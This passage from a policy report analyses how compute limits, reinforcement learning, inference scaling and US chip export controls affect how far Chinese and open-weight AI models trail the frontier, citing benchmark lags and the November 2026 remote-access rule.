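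Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that this work runs on independent copies of the model. Each copy needs only enough chips to hold the weights, plus some extra memory for the text. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 1-trillion-parameter model take up a terabyte, which would fit on seven to nine of Huawei's Ascend 950s. Generation also suits those chips better than pretraining does, because Nvidia's lead in memory speed is smaller than its lead in arithmetic speed.

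The copies can also be far from the chips that update the weights. Sending new weights for a trillion-parameter model takes 16 seconds over the 1-terabit link assumed earlier. If the copies receive new weights every ten minutes, the link is busy less than 3 percent of the time. The answers are much smaller than the weights, with a batch of 8,192 answers of 10,000 tokens each taking up about a third of a gigabyte at four bytes per token.

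Khatri and colleagues tested a setup in which some chips generated answers while others updated the weights. The generating chips did not wait for each update to finish, so some answers came from slightly outdated weights. Letting the updates get up to eight steps ahead worked best. Training reached about the same final performance as a more conventional method but used less compute, because fewer chips sat idle.

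Adding more slow chips speeds up training only up to a point. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in 650 rounds, each of which generated 8,192 answers and used them for 16 updates. If each round had to wait for one answer of the maximum length, at an assumed 50 tokens a second, the waits would total about six days, however many chips DeepSeek used. Overlapping the rounds reduces this delay, but chips that generate each answer slowly still delay training.

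Splitting the work between different makers' chips could also cause errors. Even on the same chips, the software that generates answers and the software that updates weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the highest success rate achievable through training from 52 to 61 percent. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that training a mixture-of-experts model was stable only if the update used the same experts that had produced the answer. A developer generating on Huawei chips and updating on Nvidia chips would probably have to correct for larger mismatches.

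### How much more reinforcement learning helps

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s to study how performance improves with more reinforcement learning. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They fitted the results with

gain = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

where C is the compute used, M is the compute that gives half the maximum gain, and B sets how steeply performance rises. They fitted the curve to the first half of their largest run and correctly predicted its performance at the end, after 100,000 chip-hours.

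In one comparison, B was about 2 for their best method. With that value, the formula gives:

| Compute relative to M | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

A tenfold compute gap can therefore matter a lot or very little. If the leader has 10 times M and a holdout has M, the leader gets 99 percent of the gain and the holdout gets half. If the leader has 40 times M and the holdout has 4 times M, the holdout gets 94 percent and almost matches the leader.

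Developers can raise the performance ceiling of reinforcement learning by allowing longer answers or using a larger model. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but improved the eventual result. A larger model helped even more. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Good pretraining therefore makes later training more productive, and a holdout with a weak pretrained model can't fully make up for it with more reinforcement learning.

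These experiments were small by frontier standards. At the speed assumed earlier for GB300s in training, 100,000 chip-hours would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 2 percent of the estimate for pretraining Kimi K3. The true figure is lower because generation uses chips less efficiently. The curves also come mainly from maths, where software can check an answer immediately. Tasks that take hours to attempt, or that only an expert can judge, may need much more compute for each useful score.

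Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, estimates that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. One reason is that a model receives feedback on every token in pretraining, while in reinforcement learning it may generate 10,000 tokens and then receive feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

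This doesn't make pretraining 1,000 times more useful per hour. Most of what a model learns from web pages has little to do with solving hard problems, and R1-Zero improved greatly from reinforcement learning that used less than 4 percent as much compute as its pretraining. Ord's argument is better evidence about what happens once the easy gains are gone. If each further improvement needs many more attempts, the developer with the most compute will have a large advantage in reinforcement learning too.

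### Post-training's growing share

DeepSeek's reports show how quickly post-training has grown. The last column gives the increase in total training compute if a developer then triples post-training compute.

| Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | Increase in the total from tripling it |
|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| R1-Zero (January 2025) | 3.75% | 7% |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | over 10% | over 18% |

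At first, tripling post-training compute barely increased total training compute. Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate it would grow from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 100 percent in eight months, which is why Epoch AI thought in September 2025 that such growth could last little more than another year. Khatri and colleagues note that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

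For V3.2, DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning to train specialist models in six areas, including maths, programming and web search. It then trained a single model on their answers and put it through more reinforcement learning. The tasks included about 25,000 software problems and 50,000 search questions. Specialists can train on separate clusters, so this method spreads the work out further.

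In DeepSeek's own tests, post-training brought V3.2 close to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in mathematics but not in broad knowledge. V3.2 scored 93.1 percent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with Gemini's 95.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, V3.2 scored 25.1 percent and Gemini scored 37.7. DeepSeek attributes its model's narrower knowledge to fewer total training FLOP. It didn't test this explanation in a controlled experiment, and Google's data may also have been better. But DeepSeek planned to increase pretraining even though it had strong reason to look for a cheaper solution.

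A later DeepSeek release shows how much a developer can improve a model without new pretraining. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek published V4-Flash-0731, which has the same size and architecture as its April preview. According to DeepSeek, the new version substantially outperforms the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several tests of coding and agent tasks. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute the improvement over the April preview to additional post-training alone. Reinforcement learning improves coding and agent skills most easily, so the result is little evidence of better knowledge in other fields. Mistral's three weeks of extra reinforcement learning on Large 4 had a similar effect.

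Epoch AI uses an example to explain OpenAI's choice. GPT-4.5 might have cost about $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With newer methods for training reasoning models, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match its performance for about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate and depends on the test.

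OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the compute for experiments, which need more compute on a larger model. Competition also made it harder for OpenAI to wait. Transformer quotes Epoch AI's Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models was growing fivefold a year, which would be a 56-fold increase over the same period. The size of the largest run therefore exaggerates the compute a holdout needed to match the best model at that time. Epoch AI expected the pattern to end and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, and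 probably more than GPT-4.5. It made that forecast a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the forecast is not evidence of how OpenAI trained it.

### How developers divide their compute

Frontier developers rarely publish how they divide compute between experiments, training and serving users, but spending figures give a rough idea. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, including final training runs. Epoch AI's later work on who uses the world's chips cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year. Together, these figures suggest that a little over half went to research and training, and the rest mostly to serving users. The two figures may come from different accounting methods, so the split could easily be off by ten percentage points.

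Final training runs probably used a small part of OpenAI's research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 would be only 4 percent of that. OpenAI trained other models too, but much of the money must have gone to experiments. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the largest run took less than a quarter of the chip-hours. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate the final run's share at a fifth or less for a large Chinese model.

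Smaller developers may divide their compute differently. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers publish unusually full details. Pretraining took most of the chip-hours, and post-training took about nine days. The team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, because theory offers less guidance for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. Testing intermediate versions also took a larger share of compute during post-training, since reasoning models produce long answers.

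A developer can need more chips even when its final training run gets smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, even though its main new model in 2025 used less training compute than the previous one.

### Two effects of inference-time scaling

A developer or user can also improve results without changing the weights. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, try a problem many times, or keep working with tools such as a web browser. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent when software took the most common of several answers. V3.2's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, rose from 51.4 to 67.6 percent when software cleared the results of old searches so the model could keep going.

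Extra inference compute can partly replace training. DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale, a variant of V3.2, with a weaker penalty for long answers. It almost matched Gemini 3 Pro's rating on Codeforces programming problems (2,701 against 2,708), but used an average of 77,000 tokens per problem, compared with Gemini's 22,000. A holdout with a less efficient model may therefore match a leader's results by using three or four times as many tokens per answer.

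Dependence on inference-time compute makes published weights less useful to people with little compute. Anyone can download the model, but someone with a single server can't run it for as long, or as many times at once, as a company with 100,000 chips. Restricting weights may therefore matter less for abilities that need a great deal of inference, because the cost already limits who can use them.

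High inference costs offer weak protection when a user needs only a few good answers. For the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, DeepSeek generated 500 candidate programs per problem and submitted 50 of them, enough for a gold medal. At 77,000 tokens each, 500 attempts would take 38.5 million tokens. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite a test in which a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, including the prompts. At that rate, eight of those chips would process nearly 9 billion. Even if only a tenth of those tokens were newly generated, the eight chips could produce all 500 attempts in about an hour. High inference costs would therefore do less to stop a small group from solving one dangerous problem than to stop it from running thousands of agents around the clock.

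The cost of a given result also falls over time. Estimates of algorithmic progress, including one for the cost of running a model, put the halving time at six to eight months. At that pace, a task that costs ten times too much today becomes affordable in 20 to 27 months. V3.2 already includes one such saving, sparse attention. When the model writes a new token, a small component picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the main calculation uses only those. At the end of a text of 131,000 tokens, that is one sixty-fourth of the earlier tokens, though the small component still scans all of them. Developers may use such savings to let their models work longer, so the newest abilities could stay expensive while older ones become cheap.

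A developer can improve a model's weights by using inference-time scaling to make training data. To train the final version of R1, DeepSeek had a partly trained version write several answers to each question and kept only the correct ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, brought the set to roughly 4.3 billion tokens. Training on good answers makes a model more likely to get the next question right on its first attempt. The developer pays for the extra inference once, and everyone who later gets the weights benefits.

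A developer can run its best model for much longer than customers would pay for, keep the best answers and train the next model on them. The developer with the most chips can do this on the largest scale. If it publishes the new model, a user with one server gets abilities that once took a large cluster to produce. In maths and coding, software can often identify which answers to keep. How long the cost of inference protects against misuse therefore depends on how well this method works in other fields.

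### Training across several sites

Pretraining is harder than reinforcement learning to spread across distant sites. In the earlier example of two sites training a trillion-parameter model, each exchange took 16 seconds and each training step took 4. If both sites ran 500 steps on their own copies before exchanging updates, they would train for 2,000 seconds between exchanges, and the exchanges would take less than 1 percent of the total time. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, works in roughly this way. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so combining them may produce a worse model than training on one cluster would.

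OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a frontier model, across several clusters because the compute "was not available as part of one cluster", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. The quotation doesn't include the distance between the clusters or the speed of the links, and sites joined by dedicated fibre are very different from sites in several countries sharing ordinary connections. Still, the example shows that the largest single site in a country is not a firm limit on the models its developers can pretrain.

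### Whether the bottleneck loosens or tightens

These methods help most where chips are plentiful but scattered. If a country had ten clusters of 3,200 H100s each and no run could span more than one cluster, it could complete a pretraining run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, but not one of 10²⁶. It could use one cluster for the 10²⁵ FLOP run and the other nine for experiments and reinforcement learning. The orders of 200 or 300 smuggled chips that sellers described would be far too small to pretrain a large model, but each could run many copies of one. Chips a developer rents in several countries would be useful in the same way.

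This also makes a holdout harder to find. An inspector looking for one enormous cluster could miss a developer who generates answers at dozens of ordinary data centres, where the work looks much like serving customers. Export controls that target only the fastest training chips would still let the developer generate answers on slower ones.

Competing at the frontier may nevertheless take more compute than before, because a developer now needs it for pretraining, experiments, reinforcement learning and generating data. ChinaTalk calculated that China's developers together had only about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training and research. If OpenAI used a little over half of its 1.7 million for training and research, it had about seven times as many. Both numbers are rough, but scattered chips cannot close a gap of that size. A leader can also use the same methods to get more from its own chips.

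Compute therefore probably becomes less of a bottleneck for reaching a fixed capability level and more of one for reaching the frontier. A restriction on weights set at a fixed capability level would also have to account for pretrained models already public. Stopping new pretraining runs would not stop a developer with a few hundred chips from improving those models, though the quality of the original pretraining limits how much they can improve.

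## Benchmark comparisons: how far the best open weights trail the frontier

Chips matter to a restriction on model weights only because developers use them to train models. Researchers compare those models by capability lag, the time a follower takes to match a score after the leader reaches it. For the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, estimates from 2026 range from about three to nine months.

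### How to measure a lag

An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. DeepSeek released the weights of V3.2 on 1 December 2025. In a table from Epoch AI, the model scores 146.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. The first closed models to score that high were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April 2025, so the lag was seven and a half months.

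Other reasonable choices give very different answers for the same model:

| Choice | Lag of DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|
| Count from o3's release | 7.5 months |
| Count from o3's announcement on 20 December 2024 | 11.4 months |
| Count GPT-5 as a tie | 13 days |
| Divide the gap in points by the frontier's yearly gain | 6 months |

GPT-5's score of 150.0 falls within V3.2's confidence interval of 143.3 to 152.5. If the two models count as tied, V3.2 was behind the frontier only because Google had released Gemini 3 Pro 13 days earlier. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much the estimated lag can depend on the rule for ties. The last row uses V3.2's 7-point gap to Gemini 3 Pro and Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024.

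The lag between open and frontier models is smallest on the day an open model is released, and it grows until a better open model appears. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 five months after Gemini 3 Pro had achieved a higher score. Without a better open model, the lag would have grown to more than six months by the end of May.

The measured lag also depends on the test, as GLM-5.2 showed when the Chinese developer Z.ai released it in June 2026. It matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cybersecurity tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

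### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using other researchers' data. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes two estimates from autumn 2026. The table shows these two and the other main estimates.

| Source | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | open and closed models, ECI | 3 months |
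| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | open and closed models, ECI | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | open and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | open and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
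| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The average lags of seven months for Chinese models and four for open ones cover different periods and use different rules for ties, so they do not show that open models are ahead of Chinese ones. In the Chinese comparison, Epoch AI counted two models as equal if their scores were within 1 point. In the open-model comparison, it refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

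The estimates do not show a clear trend. AISI found a narrower gap in cyber capabilities in 2026 than in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in general capability rose slightly. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post by the company Doubleword, averages the lag over 18 benchmarks and finds that it has stayed at just under five months. But in coding, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other tests they fell moderately further behind.

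AISI's cyber results also show why a single lag figure can mislead. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. AISI also ran a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against using any of its cyber results to draw conclusions about other capabilities.

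It also warns that the lag may not predict how soon open models will match the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. This explains how it could be only four to seven months behind while the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

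Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, looked much closer to the frontier on its developer's chosen tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, on 12. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested its ability to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

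### The reports of November 2026

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. It starts from a three-to-six-month estimate that it attributes to Mozilla, and argues that the lag could grow because of tighter rules on rented chips and better defences against distillation. It gives no source or calculation for the nine-month figure, which is best read as a guess about the future. Mozilla's announcement of its report on open-source AI describes the gap as 3 percent of performance, which can't be converted into months. An average also hides large differences between tests. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* notes that GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the best open model scored 67.9.

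Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It presents this as a gap in general intelligence, but Epoch AI's figure covers only cybersecurity.

The index scores in the article come from Artificial Analysis. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, which is good evidence that American developers had a clear lead. The gap was 18 points, up from 9 in June, when the leader had 60 and GLM-5.2 had 51. This increase is weak evidence of how much the lead had grown, because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. Converting the 18 points into months would require the date when a closed model first scored 47 on the new version of the index.

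### A tenfold compute gap and a lag of months

These lags are short given the size of the compute gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it on the ECI with an estimated one-eleventh of the training compute, though the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. It also scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much compute, probably inefficiently.

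If the follower's compute triples each year and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds, the delay formula gives a lag of 13 months for a tenfold compute gap. Under the same assumptions, a lag of four to seven months implies a gap of only two- to fourfold. Something else must therefore explain the remaining factor of roughly three to five, or about two if the lag is really nine months.

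Greater efficiency could explain this only if Chinese developers gain more from it than American ones do. Epoch AI doubts that they discover new methods faster, because experiments also need compute and the richest laboratories can pay more for researchers. Copying methods is easier than discovering them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. However, American laboratories can copy Chinese methods too, and even a developer that learns a method immediately needs months to train a model with it.

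Distillation favours the follower more clearly. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it narrows the effective compute gap by a factor of several, but less than ten. That is about the size of the missing factor, though other explanations could explain it equally well. MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, three times the earlier estimate for all three accused laboratories combined, which assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange.

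The tests may account for some of the missing factor. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* finds that these benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. A measured lag of four months could therefore be nearly eight. But private tests may underrate Chinese models, which researchers often run through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, because a poor host can lower the score.

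China may have more compute than the narrowest counts include. Counting smuggled and rented chips reduces the national compute gap from a factor of about 14 to about 5, and the formula's delay from 14 months to about 9.

American developers may use their best models privately before releasing them. Epoch AI's table, for example, lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and without a score. If a leading developer uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one.

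### What benchmarks can separate

Researchers can test for tuning by comparing a model's scores on public questions with its scores on questions that no developer has seen. Benchmark scores can also hint at distillation. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97. On difficult science questions it scored 34 percent, compared with R1's 72. A follower model that does well in mathematics but poorly on broad knowledge may have relied on distillation, but any small model can show the same pattern.

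Benchmark scores can't show how many chips a developer used, whether it smuggled or rented them, or how efficient its methods were. To work that out, researchers would need reliable figures for training compute, which few leading developers publish. A sudden change in one of the possible causes of the lag can help researchers identify its effect if the others stay the same. But in 2026, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in the same months as the government tightened its rules on rented chips, so either could explain a longer lag afterwards.

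### What a lag leaves out

A model can match an older rival's score and still be less useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it received in January 2025. It describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. Long tasks are harder for trailing models because one failed step can prevent all later steps, as in AISI's simulated attack.

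Benchmark lags also leave out the compute needed to serve users. This omission matters less for a restriction on weights than for competition between companies, because people who download the weights supply their own chips. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one of its longest simulated attacks costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

A model that is months behind the frontier can still be harmful. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

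### What the lag means for the number of capable countries

The number of countries that can produce frontier weights depends on how close to the best model a country's models must be. Every model at the top of the ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, so only the United States qualifies under the strictest definition. If models up to a year behind count, China also qualifies on nearly all of these estimates.

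France may also qualify, though the evidence is weaker. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9, about eight months after OpenAI's o1-mini passed that level. The score's confidence interval is so wide that the lag could be more than two years. Mistral also did not publish the model's weights. Few other countries have models with enough published results to measure a lag.

A roughly tenfold compute gap has therefore kept China slightly behind the frontier. American developers already keep their most capable weights private, so the lag of open models roughly measures how long a restriction by the United States alone would remain effective at a given capability level. On these estimates, that would be three to nine months. The lag could be longer if American companies also limited access to their best models, which would make distillation harder.

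## Policy changes as tests: what chip controls did to training abroad

Benchmark lags show how far Chinese developers trail, but not how much further they would trail with fewer chips. Changes in American export controls offer a rough test of this, because they alter the supply of chips on a known date. The test is rough because something else usually changed at about the same time.

### Limits on the chip, 2022 to 2024

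The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. It tightened them a year later with several rules, including *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS says the controls aim to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips.

The 2022 controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, which matched the H100's speed in AI arithmetic but had slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them.

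The 2023 rules dropped the test of link speed and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a chip's rated speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main limit was 4,800, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100, which made it slow for pretraining and good for inference.

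China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 percent to about 17 percent after the first controls, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. But Nvidia's total revenue more than doubled over those years, so its sales to China rose in dollars. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, and demand for AI chips grew sharply worldwide. Chinese firms might have bought far more without the controls, but the sales figures can't show how much more.

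### The H20 halt and the H200 permission

In April 2025 the American government stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence. Huawei then became China's largest source of new computing power by rated speed, partly because of the halt. An H20 also has only about 15 percent of an H100's rated speed, so one Huawei 910C counts for as much as five H20s. And Huawei had acquired many of the logic dies and much of the memory for its 2025 chips before the halt.

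The American government allowed H20 sales again that summer. In August, the Chinese government warned companies to avoid the chip over security and quality concerns, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Low H20 sales after that could reflect either government's policy.

The H200, a much stronger chip, had a similar history. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out how the agency would judge license applications. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters had to show that the sales would not delay American orders, have an American laboratory test every shipment, and list intended remote users. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* adds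 that the White House collects a 25 percent fee on each chip. An official statement in July 2026 said exports had been minimal. The American conditions made the chips slow and expensive to get, and the Chinese government wanted companies to buy domestic ones.

Minimal H200 exports to China are poor evidence that its developers no longer needed Nvidia. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without a decision.

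### One training run under three governments

When a company rents a chip in another country, only data crosses the border. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could therefore rent them abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle, Google and other American cloud providers.

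A chip's location, owner and user can each fall under a different government. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, at one point planned to rent 68 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. If it had rented out its own chips there to a Chinese developer, Malaysia would have had authority over the data centre, Singapore over Megaspeed and China over the developer, while the United States would have claimed authority over the chips.

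Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be the most important example. The White House has said that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, according to Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, in an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. No Thai developer had trained a comparable model.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the practice is common. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that he found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. He published this on social media, and his evidence doesn't show whether the chips were rented or smuggled.

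ChinaTalk estimates that China was renting roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, about a fifth of its compute and a third of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training. The Institute for Progress expected rented chips to make up a quarter of China's compute by the end of the year, which would be about 1.15 million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents it estimated in October. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how many other chips China has.

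### What the November 2026 rule closed

BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, effective four days later. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this threshold to 758 H100s or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. At the utilisation assumed earlier, 758 H100s would take about two and a half years to complete a training run the size of K3's.

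Linked data centres count as one, even if they share work only over a network, so a developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a training run across many small sites. The rule also covers companies with a Chinese parent. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule reaches customers who train models for Chinese firms. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, BIS presumes that the chip seller knows about a prohibited use.

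The rule also requires exporters to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. It leaves foreign factories fewer ways to make advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). BIS will review applications case by case. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is to "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator with no plans to buy more American chips might accept that penalty.

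The rule leaves some routes open. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to change this. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An inspector would find it hard to prove that chips used for recommender systems had never trained a language model.

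The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to regulate it. BIS now says that its 2023 rules already prohibited much of this renting.

### A crowded month

The rule's starting date doesn't cleanly separate "before" from "after", because companies had reason to expect the rule. In July 2025, Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* described a draft rule on shipments to the two countries. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. At about the same time, Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI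 workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then resigned for 11 days over a scandal involving Megaspeed.

Before BIS acted, Chinese companies hurried to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report from 12 November. Their rented compute may therefore have been unusually high just before the rule, which would exaggerate any fall afterwards.

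### What Z.ai and Moonshot are reported to have delayed

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that American safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware went further than Reuters and attributed the existing delay to reduced access to chips. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it can't explain much of that delay.

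Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that week, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.5 should have about 3 trillion. This fits the distinction Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution draws in VOA's report. He expects limits on rented chips to slow the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Intermediate releases depend on post-training, and he expects defences against distillation to slow those.

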